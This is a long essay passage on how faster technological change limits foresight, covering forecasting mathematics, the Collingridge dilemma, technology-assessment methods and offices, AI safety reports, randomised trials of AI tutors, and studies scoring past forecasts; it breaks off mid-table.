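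Suppose her forecast stops being useful when the top of its range is ten times the bottom. That takes 35 years if s is 0.02 a year and 11.7 years if s is 0.06, so tripling the uncertainty about the rate cuts the horizon to a third.

The growth rate does not appear in that formula. If one quantity grows at a rate of 0.05 a year and another at 0.40, and s is 0.02 for both, the forecaster expects the slow one to have grown between 1.8-fold and 18-fold after 35 years, and the fast one between 380,000-fold and 3.8 million-fold. In both ranges, the top is ten times the bottom. The fast quantity is easier to forecast for some purposes, such as estimating when it will have grown a thousandfold. Her range for that is 83 to about 400 years for the slow quantity and 16 to 19 years for the fast one.

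A high rate alone therefore does not shorten the horizon, but it would matter if fast-changing things also tended to have more uncertain rates. Farmer and Lafond found something close to this in the price histories of 53 technologies, from milk production to DNA sequencing. Technologies that improved faster had noisier progress, with noise measured as the typical size of a single year's departure from the trend. On their fitted line, the noise equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and the line accounts for 87% of the variation. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. Perhaps investors accept more risk for faster progress, or perhaps faster progress amplifies fluctuations.

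Yearly noise contributes to s, though the two are distinct, because a noisier record makes the underlying rate harder to estimate. In Farmer and Lafond's model, forecast errors come partly from the accumulation of new shocks and partly from the forecaster's misestimate of the rate. If the noise is K and the forecaster has m years of past data, the variance of the error after T years is roughly K²(T + T²/m).

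We can put their fitted line into this formula for a forecaster with twenty years of data, keeping the tenfold standard. The horizon is about 45 years for a technology that improves at 0.05 a year, so that its price falls by about 5% annually, and about four years for one that improves at 0.40, so that its price falls by about a third annually. In calendar years, the forecaster sees about a tenth as far with the faster technology. But the price of the slow technology falls to about a ninth in 45 years, and the price of the fast one falls to about a fifth in four, so the forecaster sees about half as far when we measure the horizon by the amount of progress it covers.

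This evidence compares different technologies, so it doesn't show that a particular technology becomes less predictable when it speeds up. Some of the fastest-improving technologies were also steadier than the line implies. Transistors improved at a rate of about 0.50 a year with noise of 0.24, below the 0.40 that the line implies.

In the second illustration growth is hyperbolic, so the growth rate rises along with the quantity. The quantity starts at 1 and after t years equals 1/(1 − at). The forecaster knows only that a lies between 0.035 and 0.045 a year. After ten years her range for the quantity is 1.5 to 1.8, which is too narrow to matter much. At year 20 it is 3.3 to 10, and at year 22 it is 4.3 to 100. After year 22.2 the range has no upper limit, because the faster curve has reached infinity. The slower curve is still below 5 at that point and does not reach infinity until year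 28.6.

Here faster change does shorten foresight. Growth at each moment depends on all the growth so far, so the effect of a small error in estimating a keeps growing. Watching the early years doesn't help much, because the two curves differ by less than a fifth after a decade, and a forecaster with rough measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

Genewein and colleagues expect that friction would normally bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it became infinite, though nobody knows where the bend would come for AI systems that speed up AI research. Suppose that growth stops at 1,000. The faster curve reaches that ceiling at year 22.2 and the slower one at year 28.5. For the roughly six years in between, the forecaster cannot tell whether the quantity is still near its starting value or has hit the ceiling. After that she is certain again, provided she knew where the ceiling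 was. Her middle estimate is nearly useless during those years. With a at 0.04, it is 10 at year 22.5, when the true value could be 4.7 or 1,000, and a planner who had prepared for 10 would be badly prepared for 1,000.

Faster change shortens foresight under some patterns of growth but not others. It shortens foresight most when each advance speeds up the next, as in the theory of an intelligence explosion.

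### Power that reaches further than foresight

Foresight can also become inadequate without getting shorter, if the effects of people's actions last longer. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that this had already happened. In his account, people's actions in earlier times mostly affected their neighbours and contemporaries, and nobody blamed a person for the remote consequences of a well-meant and well-considered act. People didn't need to know much about the distant future because they had little power over it.

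The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and far into the future. They accumulate, and many are irreversible. Each generation has to act in unprecedented circumstances that earlier generations' technology created, "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know as much about the consequences of their actions as the scale of those actions demands. He also thought they could not fulfil this duty, because predictive knowledge "falls behind" the technical knowledge that gives people their power.

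This argument compares the foresight people have with the foresight they need. Assessors might see twenty years ahead where their grandparents saw only ten. But if the grandparents' rubbish rotted within a few years, and waste from the assessors' power stations will be dangerous for thousands, the assessors' foresight is far less adequate than their grandparents' was. Jonas could therefore be right even if forecasts have improved.

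He made a stronger case that power was growing than that prediction was failing, which he mostly asserted. One of his own examples counts against the second claim. He reasoned that if medicine abolished death, people would have to stop having children, and the world would fill up with old people who already knew one another. He used simple arithmetic to work out an important social consequence of a technology that did not exist. His argument also depends more on how long effects last than on how quickly they arrive. A technology that spread slowly but did permanent damage would create the same gap between power and foresight. Speed widens the gap when effects pile up before anybody has noticed the first of them.

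### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on science and technology, treated this as a problem of timing in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can control it but cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

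The consequences of a new technology become known late because they depend on products nobody has built yet and habits nobody has formed. Controlling it becomes costly because of entrenchment: other technologies, firms and households come to depend on it, so changing it means changing all of them. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge found the worst problems in technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and big irrigation schemes. Competition can make things worse because rival firms concentrate on improving the same design and stop looking for alternatives.

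Forecasts can also add to entrenchment, through a process Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy. Demand then rises as the planners predicted, partly because they acted on the prediction. Anyone who later checked the forecast would credit them with foresight, although a lower forecast might also have come true.

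People have managed to control technologies, so the dilemma must have exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains some of them. A new technology may do harm in a familiar way. Engineers can calculate a new engine's fuel consumption and exhaust before anyone buys one, because the same laws of chemistry apply. The article concludes that difficulty and delay arise more with newly discovered mechanisms of harm than with new technologies. Regulators often act late even when they understand the mechanism, as when they let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up. They usually catch up, which is good enough as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

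Whether speed tightens the dilemma depends on how the evidence arrives, as a third illustration, again with invented numbers, shows. Suppose a technology takes twenty years to become entrenched and evidence of harm appears after ten. People then have ten years in which they know about the harm and can still change the technology easily. Now suppose people adopt the technology four times as fast, so that it becomes entrenched in five years.

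If the harm is a disease that takes ten years to develop, the evidence still arrives in year 10, five years too late. But if the evidence accumulates in proportion to use, faster adoption brings it sooner. For example, if one new user in a million has a dangerous reaction on the first day, and doctors notice the pattern once there are ten million users, they now notice it after two and a half years instead of ten, which still leaves two and a half years to act.

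"In proportion to use" can also mean in proportion to the total time people have spent using the technology. Doctors may need fifty million years of use, added up over everyone, rather than ten million users. At the original pace of a million new users a year, the technology reaches both totals in year 10. At the faster pace of four million a year, it has ten million users after two and a half years, but most of them started recently, and together they have only 12.5 million years of use. The total reaches fifty million in year 5, when the technology becomes entrenched.

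| Pace of adoption | What reveals the harm | Evidence appears | Technology is entrenched | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Any of the three below | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years |
| Four times faster | Ten years of waiting | Year 10 | Year 5 | None |
| Four times faster | A set number of users | Year 2.5 | Year 5 | 2.5 years |
| Four times faster | A set total of years of use | Year 5 | Year 5 | None |

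Even in the favourable case, people have only a quarter of the time they had before. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law would have had ample time at the original pace but will now be too late. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that public institutions observe, interpret and respond to the effects of AI-controlled robots much more slowly than firms can deploy them. Liu admits that data on the deployment of robots run by general-purpose models are still thin, so for now this is a warning about what may happen.

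The illustration depends on entrenchment keeping pace with adoption, which it may not. Millions of people can take up a phone app within months and drop it in a week if nothing else depends on it, while a sewer system spreads slowly and is almost impossible to replace. The speed of adoption is therefore a poor measure of how much time remains, unless an assessor also knows what people have built on the technology.

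Writers on AI policy now use versions of Collingridge's argument. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge. It adds that rules can become entrenched too, a danger missing from Collingridge's short statement. A government that acts too early may be stuck for years with a measure that doesn't work.

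*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma with what lawyers call the pacing problem, in which legal institutions can't keep up with technological change. It repeats the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after the systems were in wide use. This is consistent with the idea that speed has removed the time between discovering a technology's risks and its entrenchment, but doesn't establish it, because Collingridge would have expected late evidence at any speed. To show that speed was responsible, researchers would have to find that the evidence came at a later stage of entrenchment than it did for technologies that spread slowly.

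### Whether assessors can speed up too

In all of these arguments, the people who study a technology work at the same pace as before while everything else accelerates, but their work might speed up too. Lübbe himself pointed out that forecasting had become an industry, with firms of a kind that did not exist sixty years earlier. Pocket diaries had once covered a single year. Businesses now handed out three-year diaries, and one forecasting company offered a long-range planner that ran to 2010. People were planning further ahead just as the future was becoming less certain, although planning further ahead does not in itself make predictions more accurate.

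Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they began to publish updates between the yearly editions of their AI safety report because a single annual report could not keep up. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes automated checks that compare AI systems with ethical rules in machine-readable form and run as often as developers release new versions.

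In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that acceleration would be uneven, because nobody can speed up human thought and conversation very much, and many institutions follow fixed schedules. They accept that nothing would be lost if everything accelerated equally, since the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner. They compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which technology advanced at its usual speed but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the events of the past century happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

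The reply therefore holds only if assessors can speed up every slow stage of their work. If an assessment takes ten years, with six spent waiting for evidence, two on analysis and two on a government's decision, software that did the analysis instantly would cut the total to eight years. Keeping up with a fourfold acceleration would mean cutting it to two and a half, so even with instant analysis, the evidence and the decision together would have to take less than a third of the time they take now.

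Evidence of harm can come sooner only if it accumulates quickly with use, if assessors can deduce the harm from mechanisms they already understand, or, possibly, if a good enough simulation can replace some of the waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in subjects that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and least where people need slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. Research in a faster subject could therefore produce an invention whose effects can be studied only through slow or expensive experiments. AI systems would also have to forecast social effects well, an ability that forecasting tournaments have only partly tested.

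Automated checks have a narrower use than the proposal for them suggests, because someone has to write down a rule before a program can check it. The checks could deal with harms that people have foreseen and stop firms from ignoring them, which would be valuable, but they would do little about consequences that nobody had thought of.

Making decisions might be easier to speed up than gathering evidence, because people set many of the delays in decision-making. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least fifteen days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this rule may help explain why the meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. A government could quickly shorten such a notice period. But some delays exist so that people outside the agency can read the evidence and object, and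 removing them would speed up the decision partly by making it less informed.

Someone would also have to pay for faster assessment. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and easy for a firm to collect, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared by everyone. A firm can sell the results of faster research, but much of the benefit of faster assessment goes to others, and the most likely effect on the firm's own business is a delayed product. Unless governments, insurers or the law give firms a reason to pay for both, they would probably use AI mostly to speed up invention, even if it could speed up assessment equally.

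## How technologies are assessed, and what each method assumes

How much assessors could speed up depends on their methods. Each method assumes that something will stay the same during the assessment, and faster change makes that less likely.

The oldest methods come from forecasting. In *Technology & the Future*, a course reader from Delft University of Technology, Mulder reports that American companies employed about 8,000 industrial researchers in 1920 and 42,000 by 1938. Companies had to choose which research projects to fund, so they wanted to know what would become possible and when. Forecasters mostly ignored the effects on society, or accepted them as necessary for progress. In the 1960s, pollution and other unwelcome surprises made that hard to defend, and technology assessment developed in response. Assessors study a technology's effects and look for points at which someone could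 still change its course.

### Extending trends and asking experts

Farmer and Lafond's work on solar panel prices is an example of trend extrapolation. The method gives a figure for a future date and ideally a range around it. An S-curve is a variant for quantities with a ceiling. Sales of refrigerators, for example, grow slowly at first, then quickly, and level off when nearly every household has one.

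The forecaster assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it and, with an S-curve, that she knows the ceiling. She can learn almost nothing about the ceiling from early data. On the most common S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that is 5 today and has an underlying growth rate of 0.4 a year will equal L/(1 + (L/5 − 1)e<sup>−0.4t</sup>) after t years, where L is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100, the quantity next year is 7.3, and if the ceiling is 1,000, it is 7.4. After ten years, the quantity is 74 with the lower ceiling and 215 with the higher one. If the technology develops slowly, the forecaster has time to watch the curve bend before anybody relies on her forecast, but a fast-developing technology may reach its ceiling before she has enough data to estimate it, or a successor may replace the technology and start a new curve.

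Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi survey in the 1950s. A coordinator sends a panel the same questions, such as the year by which half of new cars will drive themselves. The members answer without knowing who else is on the panel. The coordinator then sends back the median answer and the spread, asks members with extreme answers for their reasons, and shares those reasons anonymously. All members may then revise their answers. After two to four rounds, the answers have usually moved closer together, and the coordinator reports a median date, a range and the main arguments.

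Anonymity in a Delphi survey prevents the most eminent member of the panel from swaying the others by reputation. But members may also move towards the middle answer just because it is the middle, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The method assumes that the panel's experience is relevant, and this is the first assumption that fast change undermines. The members with the longest experience may have gained it on a technology that hardly anyone still uses. The rounds also take time, and events may settle a question before a six-month survey ends. Online versions in which members see one another's answers immediately are much quicker.

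Scenario writers describe several possible futures rather than seek a single answer. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, distinguishes prediction, which picks out the most likely future, from foresight, which helps people understand several plausible futures well enough to manage the consequences. In a common version of the method, a group chooses the two forces that matter most to a decision and are hardest to predict. A port considering a new dock might choose the volume of world trade and the price of fuel. A high and a low value for each gives four combinations, and the group writes a short history of the world for each combination. The port can then ask how the dock would do in all four.

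The stories usually have no probabilities attached, so they cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can. They are useful only if the important differences between possible futures lie along the two chosen lines. For instance, if robots made it cheaper to manufacture goods near the customer, the port's four stories might not include it. In backcasting, a group describes a future it wants by a certain date and works backwards to what would have to happen first. This assumes that people will still want that future when the date arrives.

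### Tracing and weighing consequences

Cross-impact analysis can reveal contradictions that nobody notices in a plausible story. Analysts list possible events, estimate the probability of each, and then estimate how much each would change the probability of every other. Suppose experts give cheap home batteries a 50% chance and a new fixed charge on electricity bills a 20% chance, but say the charge would have a 60% chance if batteries became cheap. These estimates can't all be right, because a 50% chance of cheap batteries and a 60% chance of the charge if that happens make the charge at least 30% likely.

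Once the analysts have corrected such errors, a computer simulates the events thousands of times, adjusting the odds as it goes, and counts which combinations occur most often. Ten events require 90 estimates of influence and forty require 1,560, so analysts tend to keep their lists short. An invention missing from the list can't affect the results, and the faster inventions arrive, the sooner a missing one will matter.

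To build a tree of consequences, an assessor starts with one technology and repeatedly asks what would follow. Mulder's example is the contraceptive pill. It first gave people a more reliable and convenient method than the condom. Greater sexual freedom followed, then more venereal disease, and eventually many people went back to condoms. If the assessor lists three consequences of the technology, then three of each consequence, the tree contains 120 after four steps. It lists possible consequences to watch for but does not indicate which will happen.

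People who draw a tree of consequences usually assume that the rest of the world stays the same while each chain unfolds. For example, AIDS contributed a good deal to the return to condoms, but no one could have included it in a tree drawn in 1960, when the pill went on sale in the United States. If other technologies and events come faster, more of them will interrupt each chain before it reaches its later consequences.

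In risk-benefit analysis, the analyst multiplies the size of each possible harm by its probability, does the same for the benefits, and compares the totals. Andrews reports complaints that such analysts claim more objectivity and precision than they can have, and that a positive total can hide the fact that some people lose. When a technology is new, the probabilities are the weakest part of the analysis because there is no record to base them on. A technology might have expected benefits of $200 million and one possible harm that would cost $10 billion. If the harm has a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is $10 million, far less than the benefits. If it has a 10% chance, the expected loss is $1 billion, five times the expected benefits. Without a record, two competent analysts could easily choose probabilities this far apart.

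Some governments, mostly in Europe, take a precautionary approach, in which regulators use the analysis to decide whether to permit a technology as well as how to regulate it. They still need the same estimates of harm, so precaution changes how they respond to ignorance but does not reduce it.

### Watching for signals and working with developers

Horizon scanners look for early signs of change. They read patents, research papers, investment news and specialist forums, discard most of what they find, and publish short notes on the rest. This helps if technologies spread more slowly than institutions respond. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) describes how much faster software now spreads. The doctoral research behind Google's search engine took around five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, which would have given a scanner years to raise the alarm. By 2010, a new method of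 predicting which links people would click could go from an academic conference to 700 million Facebook users within months, leaving a scanner who read the conference papers hardly any time to do so.

Participatory assessment involves people who are neither experts nor officials. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology popularized, a small panel of citizens studies a subject, questions experts in public and writes a report. The panel may raise worries that specialists have missed. But its members have to judge a technology that few of them have lived with, and they may change their minds as they get used to it.

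Constructive assessment, which Dutch researchers developed, tries to improve a technology's design. Developers and users run trial projects together and change the product as they learn. Andrews cites a hospital computer system for ordering treatment that was meant to reduce medical errors. Deaths rose significantly after the hospital introduced it, because it did not work as expected in real conditions. A trial project with nurses and doctors would have had a fair chance of finding the problem early. Real-time assessment goes further by having social scientists work beside researchers in the laboratory during the research.

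These forms need developers who are willing to listen and designs that are still easy to change. Mulder adds that participants may never agree, and that unpredictable effects may matter most. Frequent releases can help because a company that releases a new model every few months has many chances to correct the last one's faults. But a citizens' panel that needs half a year will always be discussing an old version.

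### The offices that do the work

Legislators have a particular reason to want assessments, because the government that proposes a technical programme usually knows more about it than they do. The US Congress created the first official assessment body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Its first director was Emilio Daddario, the former congressman behind the bill. According to Mulder, Daddario tended to avoid controversial subjects so as not to upset Congress, which the office depended on for its existence, and the office earned its good reputation later, under other directors.

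A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. It produced about 750 reports on subjects that included nuclear war, lie detectors, acid rain and missile defence. The reports generally set out options and their likely effects without recommending one. A full assessment often took one to two years.

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Republicans had won both houses the previous November and wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending too. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, and critics complained that its reports sometimes came too late for the votes they concerned. Closing it saved little money, and the delays they complained about reflected the time that careful work takes. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began doing some technology assessments in 2002 and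 set up a larger science and technology team in 2019.

In Europe, parliamentary offices came later. Mulder explains that early attempts in the 1970s failed partly because a European government normally controls the majority in parliament, so ministers thought an independent office would help the opposition. Most of today's offices date from the 1980s or soon after. They include the Dutch body that is now the Rathenau Institute, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and similar offices for the French, German and European parliaments.

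### Official assessments of advanced AI

The best-known official assessment of AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Its experts mostly review published research and run few tests of their own. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* outlines the second edition, which divides the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society. The experts acknowledged gaps. For example, they didn't have enough data to tell whether AI had so far helped computer attackers or defenders more.

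The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which has to produce a report every year, according to *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* in L'Express. The panel published its first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027. *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* in The Indian Express quotes the panel's judgement that methods of evaluating AI are themselves "underdeveloped".

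An AI model can be superseded within a year. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its successor eight months later. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) highlights the panel's finding that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, rose from 19% to 88% in one year. Two consecutive annual reports could therefore differ on whether AI systems can pass most of the test.

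The real delay is longer than a year, because a review can include only finished research. OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. A university tested a tutor built on it in autumn 2025, and the results appeared in October 2026. If the next International AI Safety Report comes out in February 2027 and cites that trial, officials will be reading about a model that is two years and nine months old.

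Governments also have models tested before release, which is much quicker. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess its capabilities, then launched it publicly on 9 July. Testers can work quickly because they ask a narrower question. They can find out in days whether a model will write a working computer attack, but no one can learn how its widespread use affects schools or jobs until millions of people are using it. Phillips also notes that AI has no standard system of independent assessment like those for medicines and aircraft, so the public largely depends on developers' goodwill.

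### AI tutors through four methods

An AI tutor is a chat program that explains material, asks questions and sets practice problems. Suppose that in June 2024 an education ministry wanted to know what would happen if it put one in every school.

It could have extended a trend, but there were two to choose from, and extrapolation itself gives no reason to prefer either. The mathematical ability of AI models was rising fast, which suggested a revolution in teaching. A forecaster who extended that curve would have concluded correctly that an AI tutor would soon know all the mathematics in the school syllabus. The record of older teaching software suggested only a modest improvement. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that experiments with mathematics software had generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread,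 and a gain of 0.10 moves an average pupil past about 4% of the others.

A Delphi panel might have included Sal Khan, founder of Khan Academy, whose AI tutor Khanmigo was one of the first in American schools. Khan told an audience that same month that AI tutoring would be the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen, as Cardoso-Silva (2026) recalls in *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* By April 2026, Khan was saying that it had been a non-event for many students.

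Someone who had studied school software could have warned Khan. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what education researchers call the five-percent problem: as a rule of thumb, only about 5% of pupils use a program as much as its makers recommend. Khan would have seen this point in the survey rounds and might have lowered his estimate, but only if the coordinator had thought to invite such a person. A panel made up entirely of experts on AI models might have agreed on a forecast as optimistic as Khan's.

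To draw a tree of consequences, the ministry would have started with a pupil who can get an explanation at any hour. That pupil asks the teacher fewer questions, so the teacher knows less about what the class finds hard. But the tutor also records every question, so a teacher who reads the record might know more than before. Researchers later found signs of both. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that students who used a tutor were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In a trial by Li, Bray and colleagues (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026), some instructors read the chat records to see where students were getting stuck. The tree would have included both possibilities but not shown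 which would be more important.

In a risk-benefit analysis, cost is the easiest part to estimate. Oreopoulos and Low put Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the AI tutor raises them by 0.07, the ministry gets nearly a quarter of the effect for less than a hundredth of the price. But a 19% chance that the tutor instead lowers scores by 0.3, perhaps because pupils stop working things out for themselves, would cancel the expected gain. In 2024 the ministry had hardly any track record from which to judge whether that chance was 2% or 40%.

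### Three trials of the direct effect

None of the four methods measures the tutor's direct effect on learning, on which any further consequences depend, so the ministry still has to guess it. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 did measure it. Google ran the earliest, in Sierra Leone, with a partner organisation. Ghahramani (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) gives the details. In August, Oreopoulos and Low reported a trial in Tennessee schools, and in October Liu and colleagues reported one at the University of Maryland.

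| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks in late 2025 | Two school years, 2024 to 2026 | One semester in autumn 2025 |
| Tutor | Gemini, in lessons that teachers planned | Khanmigo, beside exercises on Khan Academy | A GPT-4o assistant on the course website |
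| Use | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | 96% tried it, but half messaged it on a third or less of their practice days | About 15% used it at all |
| Outcome measured | A mathematics test | A mathematics test | Final course grades |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 between sections of the same course |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, while the loss in Maryland would move one down to about the 36th. A ministry that had read only one of these trials could have been confident of either a large benefit or serious harm, depending on which one it read.

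The trials tested different things under the same name. In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced each topic, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Google and Fab AI say that the tutor was one part of this arrangement. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger pupils gained more. If the relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and one equally far below gained about 0.06, so the good average result came with a wider gap between pupils.

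In Tennessee, the tutor may have had little to do with the gain. Pupils seem to learn about as much per hour from Khan Academy without any AI. Pupils in the trial messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of their messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the improvement probably came from regular practice, though they can't rule out some help from the tutor. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, emphasised a different figure from the same trial, 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate is legitimate, but a ministry has to pay for every pupil, including those who don't take part all year.

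The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that an assistant that about 85% of students never opened could hardly have lowered the average so much. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations. If only the 15% who used the assistant were affected, their grades would have dropped by about 1.9 standard deviations, roughly from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Access might also have affected the other students, for example if instructors taught differently once they knew the assistant was there. The loss could also be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The abstract of the October working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 estimate. Another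 version adds the weaker 0.29, so an official who read only the first abstract would have thought the evidence stronger than it is.

The assistant was also rarely used as a tutor. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer, and almost three quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions. How students use an AI tutor does seem to matter. At a Chilean university, emails encouraging students to use an AI assistant did not raise their midterm marks. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports that later emails, which explained how to make it act as a tutor, raised final exam results by 0.22 standard deviations. Li and colleagues let instructors at 19 universities design their own AI tools and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students sat without AI, but could not tell which of the many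 designs was responsible.

To predict the direct effect, an assessor would therefore have needed to know how teachers and pupils would use the tutor, more than how capable it was. Some of that could have been known in advance. Low use in Tennessee fits the five-percent problem, which predates these tutors, so the disappointment there was closer to an ignored consequence than an unforeseen one. But the five-percent problem would have led to the wrong prediction in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI knew about it, expected modest use, and were surprised when 69% of pupils reached the target.

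The tutors also changed during the trials. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks in Sierra Leone. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and it planned a larger redesign for after the trial. Each result therefore covers more than one version of a tutor. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI with human tutors for an American graduate entrance exam, deals with this problem by adding new AI tutors as they appear. This keeps the comparison current, but it can't show how a year with a tutor affects a pupil, because measuring that still takes a year.

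The University of Maryland's test was still useful. The university had considered giving the assistant to every instructor but tested it first, its provost told Maryland Today in *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). By October 2026, forty courses had access, and their instructors had received the findings and advice on using AI in teaching. Even if the drop in grades was due to chance, the university learned, while it could still easily change its plans, that few students opened the assistant and that most of those who did wanted quick answers.

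### Whether speculation misdirects attention

It may seem foolish to study machines that don't exist yet when assessors can't determine the effect of a tutoring system that does. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a version of this objection after reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on the risk that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They found many bold claims with little support, and little attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics on which any such future would depend. They think this literature draws regulators' attention away from present harms, and they want assessors to study how AI is already embedded in society.

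Part of the argument comes from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who criticised "if and then" reasoning about nanotechnology. A writer begins by saying that if some machine became possible, then a terrible problem would follow. A few pages later the writer has dropped the "if", and the problem seems to need action now. Lazar accepts that speculation about technology often goes wrong like this. For example, people predicted that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, because it conceivably could, but the outcome was much more complicated.

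He replies that assessors should keep the "if" but limit how far ahead they look. They should consider plausible extensions of today's systems, in a society much like today's, and ask which features would make good or bad outcomes more likely, without trying to predict what will happen overall. He calls the limit of what people can understand in this way the technological horizon. He also thinks biased decision-making software has done less harm than people feared because researchers warned about it early. If he is right, successful warnings will tend to look exaggerated afterwards, which makes it harder to judge speculative assessment fairly.

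Lazar goes too far in dismissing the worry that work on one problem takes attention from another. He says whether this happens is an empirical matter, which is true of public debate. But a parliamentary office with a dozen analysts has to choose, because an analyst who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend it on schools. His horizon also depends on society staying fairly stable, and a singularity would end that stability. He suspects that even AI able to transform every part of society lies within the horizon, because its makers would probably build it much as they build current systems. He admits that experts reasonably disagree.

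Speed is also a problem for assessments that concentrate on the present. Bareis and colleagues searched the literature in September 2024 and published in 2026, so their account of the debate was over a year old when it appeared.

The experience with AI tutors gives some support to modest speculation like Lazar's. Before Khanmigo went into schools in 2023, people worried that chatbots would do pupils' work for them, so Khan Academy designed it to withhold answers. Oreopoulos and Low cite a later experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it, while a version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Khanmigo's designers had foreseen a real danger and addressed it before anyone had measured it, though they did not foresee how seldom pupils would ask the tutor for help.

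## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

A thirty-year forecast takes thirty years to check, so several researchers have instead compared forecasts in old books and reports with what happened. The share that came true ranges from 14% in one set of technology forecasts to about three quarters in another. The difference comes partly from the forecasts themselves and partly from how the researchers scored them.

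### Four attempts to keep score

Of the four studies described here, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examines the oldest forecasts, which Americans made about new technologies and their effects. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) examines a famous list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, named a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) uses forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) uses sixteen reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects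 from space technology to population.

| | Wise | Albright | Kott and Perconti | Mullins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | American predictions of 1890 to 1940 | 100 innovations | 81 statements about ground warfare | 435 forecasts |
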